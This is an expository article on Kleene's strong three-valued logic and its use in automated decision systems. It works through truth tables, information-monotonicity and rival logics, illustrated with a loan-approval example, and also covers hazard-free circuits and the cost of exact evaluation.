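# Kleene's three-valued logic in AI systems: reasoning with "unknown" as a truth value

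## What a third truth value is for

Strong Kleene logic (K3) has three truth values: true (T), false (F) and unknown (U). The American logician Stephen Cole Kleene published it in 1938. Ordinary logic has only true and false, which is enough when the value of every input is known. K3 is for cases where some values are unknown, and its rules determine when a conclusion still follows and when it remains unknown.

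A lender might have a rule to approve a loan if the income check has passed and there is no fraud flag. If an applicant's employer has not replied, the income check has neither passed nor failed.

A program built on two-valued logic has to record a missing value as true or false. If the default is "false", the program refuses an honest applicant whose employer is slow to reply, just as it refuses one who invented a salary, and the log shows no difference between them. If the default is "true", the lender lends to people whose income nobody has checked. "False" is not always the cautious choice, either. The rule requires that an applicant have no fraud flag, so if the fraud database is down and the program records the flag as "false", the applicant passes the fraud check.

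Now suppose the applicant does have a fraud flag. The income check is still pending, but there is no need to wait for it, because the flag means rejection whether the check passes or fails. For an applicant without a flag, the decision depends on the income check, so "unknown" is the only accurate output. Either default gives the right answer for the flagged applicant and a guess for the unflagged one, and the output doesn't show which answer is the guess.

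Refusing to answer whenever any input is missing avoids guessing, but it leaves more cases unanswered as rules grow. With ten independent inputs that are each missing one time in twenty, about 40 per cent of cases lack at least one input, and in many of those the known inputs already determine the answer. The lender wants a way to answer those cases and withhold an answer only when the missing inputs could change it.

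### Propositions and truth functions

SOWISO's *Propositional Logic* defines a proposition as a meaningful declarative sentence that may or may not be true, such as "The income check has passed." A request such as "please check the income" is not a proposition. In ordinary logic, the truth value of a proposition is either true or false. Connectives ("and", "or", "not", "if … then") build larger propositions out of smaller ones.

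The connectives that matter here are truth functions, which means that the truth value of the whole statement "depends entirely on the truth-values of the simpler statements" inside it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* puts it. For example, anyone who knows the truth values of "the check has passed" and "there is no flag" can work out the truth value of the two joined by "and" without knowing anything else about the applicant. "Because" is not a truth function. "The lender refused the loan" and "the applicant has a flag" can both be true while "the lender refused the loan because the applicant has a flag" is false, since the refusal may have had another cause. A computer can store a truth function as a small lookup table that maps input truth values to an output truth value.

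The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* describes many-valued logics as generalizing the truth-functional basis of classical logic from two values to any number. But there are too many ways to do this. "And" takes two inputs, so with three values there are nine combinations. Classical logic fixes the results for the four that contain no U. The result for each of the other five could be T, F or U, which gives 3⁵ = 243 candidate definitions of "and". *Three-valued logics* (Ciucci, 2021) makes this count before narrowing the candidates.

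Intuition can fill in part of the table. The University of Strathclyde's *Tutorial 0*, written for beginners, notes that "and" is true only when both sides are, so one definitely false side makes the answer false, as with the flagged applicant. But intuitions about what "unknown" means differ, and other logicians have filled in some of the blanks differently. Kleene based his choice more strictly on what a mechanical procedure could compute.

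### Computations that never return

In the early 1930s, as a doctoral student of Alonzo Church at Princeton, Kleene was trying to find out which functions an algorithm can calculate, not how to handle missing data. Kleene (1981) recalled in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory* that one of his test cases was the search for the least number with a given property. The search tries 0, then 1, then 2, and stops at the first number that qualifies. If no number qualifies, it goes on forever. Kleene called the formula that carried out the search the "perpetual motion function".

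Suppose a program takes a natural number x and tries y = 0, 1, 2 and so on until y × y = x. For x = 9, it returns 3. For x = 10, it never stops, because no natural number squared is 10. The program therefore computes a function that has a value only when x is a perfect square. This is a partial function, which has at most one value for each input and may have none for some inputs. A total function has a value for every input.

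The search for a square root can stop as soon as y × y exceeds x and return an error code, but this kind of repair does not work in general. If we number all the programs, we can search, for each x, for the record of a finished run of program x on the input x. The search finds the record if the program stops and otherwise runs forever. Kleene's *Introduction to Metamathematics* (1952) includes a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every x, whether this search has a result. Computer scientists call the underlying difficulty the halting problem. We therefore cannot identify in advance all the inputs on which the search runs forever and exclude them.

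Church and Alan Turing, who were working on the same questions, had kept to total functions. Kleene dates the first explicit use of partial functions in the theory to his 1938 paper, *On notation for ordinal numbers*, which came from work he had done in 1936. The paper is about systems of names for the infinite numbers that continue the count after all the finite ones. The names are chosen so that a finite procedure can tell whether a name stands for zero, for the successor of another number or for a limit. Functions in a theory of this kind need to work only on some of the natural numbers. Their values elsewhere don't matter, and there may be no algorithm that gives them.

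If functions can lack values, so can propositions. Suppose the program that computes the truth of a proposition Q never stops, while the program for another proposition, R, returns "true" after a second. What truth value does "Q or R" have?

In Kleene's treatment of arithmetic, an expression has a value only when every part of it does. If χ(x) has no value, then 0 · χ(x) has none either, even though zero times any number is zero. Kleene first applied the same convention to "or" and the other connectives, and called these the weak senses. A lender following this convention would refuse to answer whenever a form had a blank in it.

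Section 64 of the book replaces the weak senses with strong ones, under which "Q or R" can be true although Q has no value. The Open Logic Project's *Kleene logics*, a chapter of an open textbook, explains the difference by how the programs for Q and R are run. If R starts only after Q finishes, an endless Q means that R never runs. If they run side by side, "Q or R" is true as soon as R returns "true", whatever Q would have done. Similarly, "Q and R" is false as soon as either program returns "false".

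Some compounds can have a truth value even when one of their parts has none. Kleene's limit on when this can happen comes from the fact that a program can't make use of Q's lack of a value. At any moment the procedure for Q has returned "true", returned "false", or not returned yet, and it never reports that it will not return. So if a procedure for "Q or R" returns "true" while the procedure for Q is still running, that answer must hold whether Q later turns out true or false. A truth table may therefore give T or F for an unknown input only if the entry would be the same whether that input were true or false. Kleene called such tables regular, and for K3 he chose the strongest regular tables, which give T or F wherever a regular table can.

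Kleene also proved that no algorithm can compute an operator that breaks this constraint. Suppose an operator called GAP returns T when its input has no value and F when its input is true or false. Applied to a proposition that becomes true if the search for program x succeeds and otherwise never gets a value, GAP returns T for exactly those searches that never end. An algorithm for GAP would therefore identify every endless search, and Kleene had already shown that no algorithm can do this. The same argument applies to any operator that gives a definite answer when an input is missing and a different one when the input arrives.

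A timeout doesn't quite solve this problem. A program can check whether the employer replied within a day, but it can't tell whether the employer will ever reply, because the empty slot looks the same whether the letter is lost or late. A lender can sensibly write a rule about the timeout, but that rule has an extra, known input.

### Undefined, or unknown

Kleene wrote the third value as a gothic u and gave it more than one reading. The first is "undefined", meaning that the procedure never produces a result. This is a fact about the procedure that someone might learn by other means, such as a proof. But the argument about regular tables uses only which results have arrived so far, so *Introduction to Metamathematics* adds the reading "unknown (or value immaterial)". This reading covers any proposition with a value that is unknown to us or that we "choose for the moment to disregard". Such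 a proposition may still be true or false.

The two readings support different inferences. Suppose someone knows that Q is true and has no information about R. If u means "unknown", they can read the truth of "Q or R" directly from the table entry for a true Q and an unknown R. If u means "undefined", they must also assume that R has to be true, false or undefined, and then check all three cases. Kleene called this assumption the law of the excluded fourth. He accepted it in classical mathematics but not from a constructive standpoint, because there may be no algorithm that tells whether R has a value.

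Kleene gave one further interpretation, and it is the one that fits the lender. It defines the values relative to a state of knowledge, such as the one reached after running the programs for Q and R up to a given stage. T, F and U then mean "known to be true", "known to be false" and "unknown whether true or false". On this reading U is temporary, so the income check can be U at noon and T by three o'clock. Fitting (1991), in *Kleene's Logic, Generalized*, builds on the same idea that if we do not know whether a sentence is true, learning more could lead us to either verdict. In one of his examples, two experts are asked a yes-or-no question, and one has said no while the other has not answered. Either answer from the second expert would complete the record.

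The third value is also useful for propositions whose value we "choose for the moment to disregard". A lender who has seen a fraud flag can cancel the income check to save the fee. The lender has then chosen to leave the check's result unknown, and the flag alone is enough to refuse the loan.

The regular tables ensure that a conclusion of T or F still holds when an unknown input becomes known. But K3 treats every T or F input as correct, so a conclusion may not hold if one of those inputs is later corrected. If the fraud team withdraws a flag because it belonged to someone with the same name, an input changes from T to F, and the refusal based on it has to be reopened.

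### Why AI systems need it

Automated systems meet all of this routinely. Some inputs are missing because a sensor has failed, a record is blank, or another service has not responded. Some computations have not finished when the decision is due, as when a search or an attempted proof reaches its time limit, which is almost exactly Kleene's own case. Researchers saw the connection early. Stanford's computer science department issued a memo containing Bochvar's *Two Papers on Partial Predicate Calculus*, an English translation of work that the Soviet logician Dmitri Bochvar had published in 1938 and 1943. The abstract justified the translation partly on the ground that functions defined by programs "cannot be guaranteed to be total". Other systems return uncertain answers, such as an image classifier that puts the chance of a tumour at 55 per cent, or a language model that answers yes on one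 run and no on the next. Forcing such outputs into true or false repeats the lender's default and hides the guess one layer deeper. With a third value, the system can pass the doubt along and still act where the doubt makes no difference. Its final output can be one of the three that Ciucci lists for three-way decision: accept, reject or undecided. Uncertain answers are the hardest of these cases. A missing reply is easy to detect, but a model nearly always produces an answer, so somebody has to decide how much doubt turns that answer into a U. Kleene's tables apply only after that decision, and a wrong answer given with high confidence enters them as a plain T or F.

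## The strong Kleene tables and the rules they obey

We can work out all of K3 from Kleene's requirement that an entry of T or F must hold however the unknown inputs turn out. A completion replaces every unknown input with true or false. If every completion gives the same result in the ordinary two-valued table, that result is the entry. Otherwise, the entry is U. Smith (2010) explains the tables this way in *Many-Valued Logics*.

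NOT has one input. A known input is already complete, so NOT T is F and NOT F is T. An unknown input has two completions, T and F, for which NOT gives F and T. These results differ, so NOT U is U.

IF p THEN q is short for NOT p OR q. It is false only when p is true and q is false, so "IF the applicant is self-employed THEN the accounts are in order" counts as true of anyone on a salary. The table below derives the entries for the two-input connectives. Where an input is unknown, the results of the completions appear before the arrow and the entry appears after it.

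| p | q | Completions | p AND q | p OR q | IF p THEN q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | TT | T | T | T |
| T | F | TF | F | T | F |
| F | T | FT | F | T | T |
| F | F | FF | F | F | T |
| T | U | TT, TF | T, F → U | T, T → T | T, F → U |
| F | U | FT, FF | F, F → F | T, F → U | T, T → T |
| U | T | TT, FT | T, F → U | T, T → T | T, T → T |
| U | F | TF, FF | F, F → F | T, F → U | F, T → U |
| U | U | TT, TF, FT, FF | T, F, F, F → U | T, T, T, F → U | T, F, T, T → U |

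Six of the fifteen entries with an unknown input are still true or false, because the known input alone determines the result. An AND is false if either input is false, an OR is true if either input is true, and an IF is true if its condition is false or its consequent is true.

### Evaluating a longer rule

Suppose the lender's rule has grown to five inputs:

(income OR guarantor) AND NOT flag AND (IF self-employed THEN accounts)

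The employer has not replied, a guarantor has signed, and the fraud database shows no flag. The applicant left the questions about self-employment and accounts blank. Evaluation starts with the innermost expressions and moves outward.

1. income OR guarantor is U OR T, which is T.
2. NOT flag is NOT F, which is T.
3. IF self-employed THEN accounts is IF U THEN U, which is U.
4. Joining the results of steps 1 and 2 gives T AND T, which is T.
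5. Joining that to the result of step 3 gives T AND U, which is U.

The verdict is U, and the steps show why. The employer's letter no longer matters, because the guarantor already makes the OR true. If satisfactory accounts arrive, step 3 becomes IF U THEN T, which is T, and the lender can approve the loan without learning whether the applicant is self-employed. If a fraud flag turns up instead, step 2 and the verdict both become F.

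The lender could also have applied the completion rule to the whole formula by trying all eight ways of filling in the three unknowns. That gives the same answer here, but the number of completions doubles with each unknown, so forty unknowns have about a trillion. K3 needs only one table lookup per connective, however many inputs are missing. For some formulas, though, it returns U even when every completion gives the same result.

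### Two ways to order three values

With F, U and T written as 0, ½ and 1, the tables reduce to arithmetic:

- NOT p = 1 − p
- p AND q = min(p, q)
- p OR q = max(p, q)
- IF p THEN q = max(1 − p, q)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the definitions of NOT, AND and OR are the same as in two-valued logic, except that ½ is also allowed as a value. The ½ ranks between false and true and is not a 50 per cent chance. AND takes the minimum of its inputs, so ½ AND ½ is ½, whereas the probability that two fair coins both land heads is ¼.

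The minimum and maximum use the truth order, which runs F, U, T from least to most true. The information order, written ⊑, ranks values by how much someone knows. U lies below both T and F, which are not comparable because a definite no is as informative as a definite yes. Changing a value from U to F therefore lowers it in the truth order but raises it in the information order.

Fitting derives both orders by treating each value as the range of classical values still possible: [0, 0] for F, [0, 1] for U and [1, 1] for T. Moving up the truth order raises one or both ends of the range, while moving up the information order narrows it. AND takes the minimum of the two lower ends and the minimum of the two upper ends, so F AND U is [min(0, 0), min(0, 1)], or [0, 0], which is F. The lower end is the result under the least favourable completion and the upper end is the result under the most favourable,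 so the minimum and the completion rule produce the same table.

### Why a settled verdict stays settled

An operator is information-monotone if an output of T or F never changes when an unknown input becomes known. In symbols, if p ⊑ p′ and q ⊑ q′, then g(p, q) ⊑ g(p′, q′). Kleene's regularity condition amounts to the same requirement. Paoli and St. John (2024), in *Editorial Introduction*, state it as a test on the truth table. If T or F appears in the row for U, every entry in that column must have the same value, and likewise with rows and columns exchanged.

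Every formula built from K3's connectives has this property. If the same inputs are recorded twice, and every input that is T or F in the earlier record has the same value in the later one, then any formula that is T or F on the earlier record keeps that value on the later one, even if some of the U's have become T or F. The proof is by induction. The claim holds for single variables, and whenever it holds for the parts of a formula, it holds for the whole.

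- **A single variable.** The claim is just the assumption about the two records.
- **NOT A.** If NOT A is T or F on the earlier record, A is F or T there. A keeps its value, so NOT A does too.
- **A AND B.** If the compound is T, both parts are T, and both stay T. If it is F, at least one part is F. That part stays F, and one F is enough.
- **A OR B.** The same argument works with T and F exchanged.
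- **IF A THEN B.** This is short for NOT A OR B, which the earlier cases already cover.

A system that uses such a formula can act on a verdict of T or F immediately, because no missing input can overturn it later. The order in which the inputs arrive doesn't matter either. A completion is a possible later record with no U left in it, so a verdict of T or F also agrees with ordinary two-valued logic under every completion. The theorem also covers inputs that disappear. If a sensor fails and its reading changes from T to U, the verdict may change to U, but it can't change from T to F.

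### No tautologies, but valid inferences

A tautology is a formula that is true whatever the values of its variables. Two-valued logic has infinitely many, starting with "p OR NOT p", the law of excluded middle. K3 has none. Set every variable in a formula to U. NOT U is U, and so are U AND U, U OR U and IF U THEN U, so each connective passes a U upward and the whole formula comes out as U. The argument applies equally to "IF p THEN p". (A language with a built-in symbol for "true" has trivial exceptions, such as that symbol alone.)

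K3 has no tautologies, but it still supports reasoning from premises to a conclusion, which is the form most everyday reasoning takes. An inference is valid in K3 if every assignment of values that makes all the premises T also makes the conclusion T. When the premises p and IF p THEN q are both T, NOT p is F. Since IF p THEN q is equivalent to NOT p OR q, q must be T. This inference is modus ponens, the standard rule for using a conditional, and it is valid in K3 just as in two-valued logic. The steps from "p AND q" to p and from p to "p OR q" are also valid in both.

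K3 lacks two-valued logic's way of discharging assumptions, which is to derive q from p and then assert "IF p THEN q" with no premises. In K3, p follows from p, but "IF p THEN p" is U when p is U, so it cannot be asserted without premises. The proof systems that logicians have built for K3 therefore contain rules of inference but no axioms, as Paoli and St. John observe. This matters little for a rule-based program, which starts from stored facts and does not need to prove anything without them.

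Contradictions are less affected than tautologies. The two-valued contradiction "p AND NOT p" is U when p is U, so it is not always F in K3. But a two-valued contradiction is never T in K3, because a formula that is T stays T under every completion, and a contradiction is F under every completion.

### Accepting whatever is not false

The definition of a valid inference counted only T as good enough for a premise or a conclusion. Logicians call the values that are good enough the designated values, and a logic consists of its tables and a choice of designated values. The philosopher Graham Priest kept Kleene's tables but designated both T and U. *The logic of paradox* (Priest, 1979) discusses sentences such as "This sentence is false" and reads the middle value as "both true and false". On a plainer reading of this logic, known as LP, a claim is designated as long as nothing has refuted it,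 whereas in K3 it must be established.

The change brings back all the tautologies of two-valued logic. Paoli (2026), in *An Introduction to Kleene Logics, Class One*, gives a short proof. Suppose a two-valued tautology is F under some assignment containing U's. If each U is replaced by F, the formula stays F by information-monotonicity, because its value was already settled. But every input is now T or F, and a two-valued tautology can't be F under such an assignment.

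But modus ponens fails in LP. Suppose the lender knows that an applicant's accounts are not in order, but doesn't know whether the applicant is self-employed. "The applicant is self-employed" is U, and "IF self-employed THEN accounts" is NOT U OR F, which is also U. Both premises are acceptable in LP, yet the conclusion, that the accounts are in order, is F. The inference from p and NOT p to an arbitrary q is also invalid in LP, because both premises can be U while q is F. It is valid in K3, but only because p and NOT p can never both be T, so it can never be used to establish q.

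Programmers make the same choice of designated values, usually without calling it that. The database language SQL uses Kleene's tables for AND, OR and NOT when a field is blank. A search returns only the rows for which its condition is T, as in K3, while a constraint on a table rejects only the rows for which its condition is F, as in LP. A row with a blank income field can therefore satisfy the constraint "income above 20,000" but not appear in a search for incomes above 20,000.

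Strict-tolerant logic sets a stricter standard for premises, which must be T, than for conclusions, which may be T or U. Paoli states that it validates exactly the inferences of two-valued logic. However, two consecutive steps can each meet the standard when the direct step does not. If A is T, B is U and C is F, the step from A to B meets the standard, and so does the step from B to C, because C is only restricted when B is T, but the direct step from A to C fails.

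### Three rival logics

Other logicians filled in the blanks of the two-valued tables differently, mostly because they had a different kind of missing value in mind.

**Weak Kleene logic**, also called Bochvar logic, uses Kleene's weak senses of the connectives, so a compound is U if any part of it is U. Bochvar read the value as "meaningless" and took it as obvious that joining a meaningless proposition to anything else yields a meaningless result. His tables suit an input that is corrupted better than one that hasn't arrived yet. Under them, p no longer implies "p OR q", because q might be meaningless. Apart from cases where the premises contradict each other, an inference is valid in this logic only if it is valid in two-valued logic and every variable in the conclusion appears in the premises. Paoli and St. John credit this theorem to Alasdair Urquhart.

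**McCarthy's logic** evaluates expressions from left to right. Under the rule in McCarthy (1960), a program examines a list of conditions in order, and the whole expression is undefined if an undefined condition comes before any true one. F AND U is therefore F, because the program stops at the F, but U AND F is U, because it never gets past the U. Aldini, Mezzina and colleagues (2026) note in *A Logical 3-valued Semantics for Nondeterministic Choice* that many programming languages work this way, including Ada, Haskell and OCaml. Programmers rely on this order when they write "x is above 0 AND y/x is above x" to avoid dividing by zero.

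**Łukasiewicz's logic**, which the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz published in 1920, is older than Kleene's. Its tables for NOT, AND, OR and IF match K3's, except that IF U THEN U is T rather than U. In numbers, IF p THEN q is min(1, 1 − p + q), so a conditional is T whenever its consequent is at least as true as its condition. This makes "IF p THEN p" a tautology, which it isn't in K3, but "p OR NOT p" is still not one.

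Three applicants are enough to tell the four logics apart on the lender's rule. None has a fraud flag.

| Applicant | K3 | Weak Kleene | McCarthy | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income T, guarantor U, self-employed F, accounts F | T | U | T | T |
| Income U, guarantor T, self-employed F, accounts F | T | U | U | T |
| Income T, guarantor T, self-employed U, accounts U | U | U | U | T |

For the first applicant, the guarantor's failure to reply makes the result unknown only in weak Kleene logic. The second applicant's case swaps the facts about income and guarantor, so a program using McCarthy's rule waits for the employer to reply and never checks the guarantor's signature. For the third applicant, the result is unknown in weak Kleene logic, McCarthy's logic and K3, but a program using Łukasiewicz's logic approves the loan.

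That approval is worrying because it may not hold. If the applicant turns out to be self-employed without accounts in order, the condition becomes IF T THEN F, and the verdict changes from T to F. Łukasiewicz's IF is not information-monotone, because it compares two degrees of truth, and the result for two unknowns can change once their values are known. That may be acceptable in a logic of possibility, which Łukasiewicz wanted, but it is a poor basis for a decision that somebody acts on before all the inputs are known. Weak Kleene logic and McCarthy's logic are information-monotone, but they give a definite T or F in fewer cases than strong Kleene logic.

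Only four of the 243 candidate tables for AND are information-monotone. Such a table must give U for T with U, U with T and U with U, because replacing each U with T or F can produce either T or F. It can give either F or U for each of F with U and U with F. Schneider and Kercher list the four tables in *Normal Forms and Decompositions of Monotone Ternary Functions*: Kleene's, the left-to-right one, its right-to-left mirror image and the strict one of weak Kleene logic.

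Kleene's connectives can define the other three. For instance, the left-to-right AND is p AND (q OR NOT p) in Kleene's tables. When p is U and q is F, this becomes U AND (F OR U), which evaluates to U, as McCarthy's rule requires. The left-to-right and right-to-left connectives cannot define Kleene's, because if every operator in a formula needs one particular input to be known before it can return T or F, so does the whole formula. Schneider and Kercher consider this a strong argument for Kleene's tables.

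### Counting the operators

The table of a two-input operator has nine entries with three possible values each, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 operators. Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026) needed to know which of them a neural circuit could safely use. In *On the Stability and Realizability of Recurrent Polynomial Surrogate Ternary Logic Gate*, they report that 197 are information-monotone, 175 are monotone in the truth order (raising an input from F towards T never lowers the output), and 20 are both.

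The 197 can be checked by hand by arranging the nine entries in a square, with U as the middle row and column. The centre is the entry for two unknown inputs. The four corners have two known inputs, and the four edge cells between them have one known and one unknown. An edge cell's completions are the two corners next to it.

If the centre is T or F, every other entry must match it, which gives two operators, "always T" and "always F". If the centre is U, it doesn't restrict the other entries. An edge cell with T or F then fixes both neighbouring corners to its own value, so two such edges that share a corner must agree, but two on opposite sides of the square can differ. A corner between two U edges can take any value.

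| Edge cells that are T or F | Ways to choose them | Free corners | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 3⁴ = 81 |
| One | 4 × 2 = 8 | 2 | 8 × 3² = 72 |
| Two sharing a corner | 4 × 2 = 8 | 1 | 8 × 3 = 24 |
| Two opposite | 2 × 2² = 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Three | 4 × 2 = 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Four | 2 | 0 | 2 |

These add up to 195, and the two operators with a settled centre make 197, about one per cent of the total.

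Some of the 197 operators cannot be written as formulas of K3. They have a U in a corner of their table, so they return "unknown" even when both inputs are known, and no combination of NOT, AND, OR and IF does that. Masao Mukaidono proved that formulas made from these connectives and the constants T and F express exactly the information-monotone operators that give T or F whenever all their inputs are known. Schneider and Kercher give a new proof. Repeating the count with two choices for each free corner instead of three shows that 84 of the 197 meet this condition. Adding U as a constant lets formulas express all 197. To reach the other 19,486, a program needs an operator that breaks the guarantee, such as a test for whether an input is missing. Adding this test to the connectives and constants makes every operator expressible.

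The 20 operators with both properties include AND, OR, the three constants and the two operators that copy one input. Damera and colleagues also include the "complements" of AND, OR and the copying operators, which can't be right because NOT reverses the truth order, so raising an input of NOT (p AND q) can only lower the output or leave it unchanged. IF is not among the 20 for the same reason, since raising its condition can turn it from true to false. Of the four information-monotone versions of AND, only Kleene's is among the 20. In weak Kleene logic, F AND U is U but F AND T is F, so raising the second input from U to T makes the result less true. McCarthy's AND fails in the same way on its first input, since U AND F is U but T AND F is F.

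## Is "unknown" really a truth value?

An applicant leaves the question about self-employment blank. The lender doesn't know whether the applicant is self-employed, but does know that the applicant either is or isn't. K3 nevertheless returns U for "self-employed OR NOT self-employed". The French computer scientist Didier Dubois traces results like this to a basic mistake, which is to treat ignorance as a truth value. He made the case in *On Ignorance and Contradiction Considered as Truth-Values* (2008), mainly against Nuel Belnap's four-valued logic, which adds a value for contradictory information. Wansing and Belnap (2010), in *Generalized truth values*, published a reply. Dubois (2010), in *Degrees of Truth, Ill-Known Sets and Contradiction*, restates the argument for logics that use Kleene's tables. It has three steps:

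1. Ignorance is a state of the reasoner and not a property of the proposition.
2. When two propositions are unknown, the status of their AND or OR depends on the relation between them.
3. A truth table takes only the two values as input and ignores that relation, so no truth table can give the right answer for every compound.

The claim about ignorance is easy to accept, because two lenders can hold different files on one applicant. "Self-employed" can then be U for one lender and T for the other, although the applicant has only one employment status. *Three-valued logics for incomplete information and epistemic logic* (Ciucci and Dubois, 2012) traces the confusion of truth with knowledge to everyday speech, in which "it is true" is often short for "I know that it is true". On its account, as in Fitting's ranges, K3's values stand for the ordinary truth values that remain possible. But Kleene's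 own "state of knowledge" reading already took T to mean "known to be true", so a defender of K3 can accept the correction and stop calling U a truth value. The correction does not apply to Kleene's other reading, "undefined", because a computation that never returns has no value for anyone.

The claim about relations raises a more serious problem. Let p be "the applicant is self-employed", with its truth unknown. Then "p OR p" is also unknown, but "p OR NOT p" is certainly true. Both formulas give OR the inputs U and U, and the table has only one entry for that pair, so it must be wrong about one of them. AND has the same problem with "p AND p" and "p AND NOT p". Statements can also be related in ways their wording doesn't show. If a form lacks a date of birth, "over 60" and "under 65" are both unknown, but at least one of them is true.

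The conclusion holds, but only one of the nine entries in each table, the one for two U inputs, can be wrong. If one input to AND or OR is known, it either settles the result or makes it equal to the other input, so Kleene's entry is right however the two inputs are related. When both inputs are U, the right answer depends on that relation: it is F or U for AND, and T or U for OR. Kleene's tables always give U. Dubois fairly calls the outcome "only an imprecise approximation" of the actual values, since K3 sometimes returns U when T or F was available, but it never returns a T or F that some completion contradicts.

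Different three-valued tables would not remove the problem. The laws of two-valued logic require a Boolean algebra, and Dubois points out that no three-element set has that structure. Extra values help only if there are enough to keep track of every completion. A formula's value could be the set of completions that make it true, with AND as the overlap of two sets. These tables would be exact, but three unknown inputs have eight completions and therefore 256 possible values, and each further unknown squares that number.

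### A rule that K3 leaves undecided

Nobody puts "p OR NOT p" in a lending policy. The same fault does turn up in ordinary rules, though. Suppose the lender wants accounts from the self-employed and payslips from everyone else:

(A AND B) OR (NOT A AND C)

Here A is "self-employed", B is "accounts in order" and C is "payslips in order". An applicant has sent satisfactory accounts and payslips, perhaps after changing jobs during the year, but has left A blank. In K3, U AND T is U, and NOT U AND T is also U, so the whole rule evaluates to U OR U, which is U. Yet the applicant satisfies the rule either way, through the accounts if A is true and through the payslips if A is false.

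One more clause repairs it:

(A AND B) OR (NOT A AND C) OR (B AND C)

The new clause is T AND T, so the whole formula is T. In two-valued logic the clause is redundant, because whenever B and C are both true, one of the other clauses is already true. Adding it therefore makes no difference in a two-valued program, but it can change the result in a program that uses K3. Circuit designers call the added clause a consensus term, which is unrelated to the consensus operator that combines the verdicts of several judges.

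Circuit designers met this problem in hardware. A multiplexer is a circuit in which a control signal A determines whether the output copies B or C, so it has the same formula as the lender's rule. U stands for a voltage that has not settled at high or low. Ikenmeyer, Komarath and colleagues (2017), in *On the complexity of hazard-free circuits*, define a hazard as an input on which a circuit outputs U even though the result would be the same however the U inputs settled. They credit the first hazard-free multiplexer to Goto, in 1949. Removing the hazard takes two extra gates, an AND and an OR.

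In 1957 David Huffman proved that every two-valued function has a hazard-free circuit. His construction lists every minimal set of facts that makes the rule true, writes each set as an AND, and joins them with OR. For the lender's rule, this gives exactly the three clauses above. If every completion makes the rule true, the known inputs are already enough, so they include one of the minimal sets, and its clause is T. If every completion makes the rule false, each clause must contain a part that is already F, because otherwise some completion would make that clause true. All the clauses are then F, and so is the rule.

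Many rules need no repair, because K3 is exact for any formula in which each unknown input appears either always under a NOT or never under one (the condition of an IF counts as being under a NOT). Such a formula is true under every completion if it is true under the least favourable one, and K3's tables compute the results for that worst case and the matching best case. When A appears both with and without a NOT, K3 combines worst cases that cannot occur together, since the worst case for "A AND B" is that A is false and the worst case for "NOT A AND C" is that A is true. The five-input loan rule from the previous section meets the condition because each of its inputs appears once. The condition is sufficient only if the inputs can vary independently, which "over 60" and "under 65" cannot.

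### True under every completion

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in the 1960s to define truth by the completions themselves. A formula is "super-true" if every completion makes it true and "super-false" if every completion makes it false. This is supervaluation. With A unknown and B and C true, it differs from K3 as follows:

| Formula | K3 | Supervaluation |
|---|---|---|
| A OR A | U | U |
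| A OR NOT A | U | T |
| A AND NOT A | U | F |
| (A AND B) OR (NOT A AND C) | U | T |
| (A AND B) OR (NOT A AND C) OR (B AND C) | T | T |

Supervaluation restores every tautology of two-valued logic and gives the same value to any two formulas that are equivalent in that logic. But it can't use truth tables, because the values of an OR's two sides don't always determine the value of the OR, which can be super-true even when neither side is.

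Ciucci and Dubois locate the difference between K3 and supervaluation by translating K3 into an epistemic logic, which has a symbol for "it is certain that". If "A OR B" is T in K3, the translation reads "A is certain or B is certain". Supervaluation requires only that "A or B" is certain. For AND the two conditions coincide, since "A and B" is certain exactly when A is certain and B is certain. Kleene's IF becomes "if A is possible, then B is certain", which is much stronger than what most people mean by "if". In the K3 part of the epistemic logic, the certainty symbol can appear only in front of a single proposition or its negation. Ciucci and Dubois call this a "severe restriction" and regard it as a drawback that comes with having truth tables.

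The restriction affects what a program can store as well as what it can infer. Suppose a credit agency reports that an applicant has a mortgage or a car loan, but not which. In a K3 record both entries are U, so "mortgage OR car loan" is also U, although the lender has just learned that it is true. Applying supervaluation to the same record doesn't help, because two U's still allow the completion in which the applicant has neither. Two propositions allow four complete situations, so there are fifteen non-empty sets of situations that a reasoner might consider possible. K3 can represent nine of them. With three propositions it can represent 27 out of 255. A program can store the agency's report as a separate input, but K3 then evaluates it independently of the other two.

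Some logicians keep Kleene's third value but express ignorance separately. Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo (2025), in *Ignorance as an excuse, formally*, study when ignorance excuses a person from blame. They borrow an example from Peels, in which a father gives his daughter chocolate that a stranger has poisoned, and the possibility never occurs to him. In their logic, the third value marks a proposition that the agent doesn't consider in a given scenario. The separate statement "The agent is excusably ignorant that p" is always true or false. A father who had heard about poisonings on the news would consider the danger possibly real, and his ignorance would not fully excuse him.

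### What an exact answer costs

K3 needs only one table lookup per connective, but supervaluation has to account for every completion. If all the inputs are unknown, checking whether every completion gives T means checking whether the formula is a tautology, which is a coNP-complete problem. A counterexample is quick to check once found, but no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and such an algorithm would prove that P = NP.

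Bund, Leshem and Medina (2026), in *Metastability-Containing Turing Machines*, extend the question from formulas to programs. No algorithm can tell, for an arbitrary program with unknown inputs, how many different outputs the completions produce. For programs that run in polynomial time, the problem is coNP-complete if any number of input bits may be unknown. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of unknown bits grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, because k unknown bits have 2ᵏ completions. If the lender's form has eight blanks, it has 256 completions, which a computer can try in well under a second. A sensible program would evaluate the rule in K3 first and try the completions only if the result is U and the blanks are few.

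The alternative is to rewrite the rule once, as Huffman did, so that K3 is exact from then on. Ikenmeyer and colleagues show that the rewritten rule can be much larger. Their main theorem covers functions that are monotone in the truth order, meaning that changing an input from false to true never makes the output false. For these functions, the smallest hazard-free circuit is exactly as large as the smallest circuit built from AND and OR alone. NOT gates can make an ordinary circuit for such a function far smaller, but they don't reduce the size of the smallest hazard-free circuit. All the strong lower bounds that complexity theorists had already proved for circuits without NOT therefore apply to hazard-free circuits too.

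One of these bounds concerns deciding whether n workers can each be given a different suitable job, given n jobs and a list of who can do what. An ordinary circuit needs at most on the order of n⁵ gates, but the size of a hazard-free one must grow faster than any polynomial. For another family of functions, the gap is exponential. Multiplying two n × n tables of true/false entries without hazards takes at least 2n³ − n² gates, so every faster method has hazards, including Volker Strassen's. Methods like his save work by adding terms that later cancel, but in K3 an unknown quantity minus itself is still unknown.

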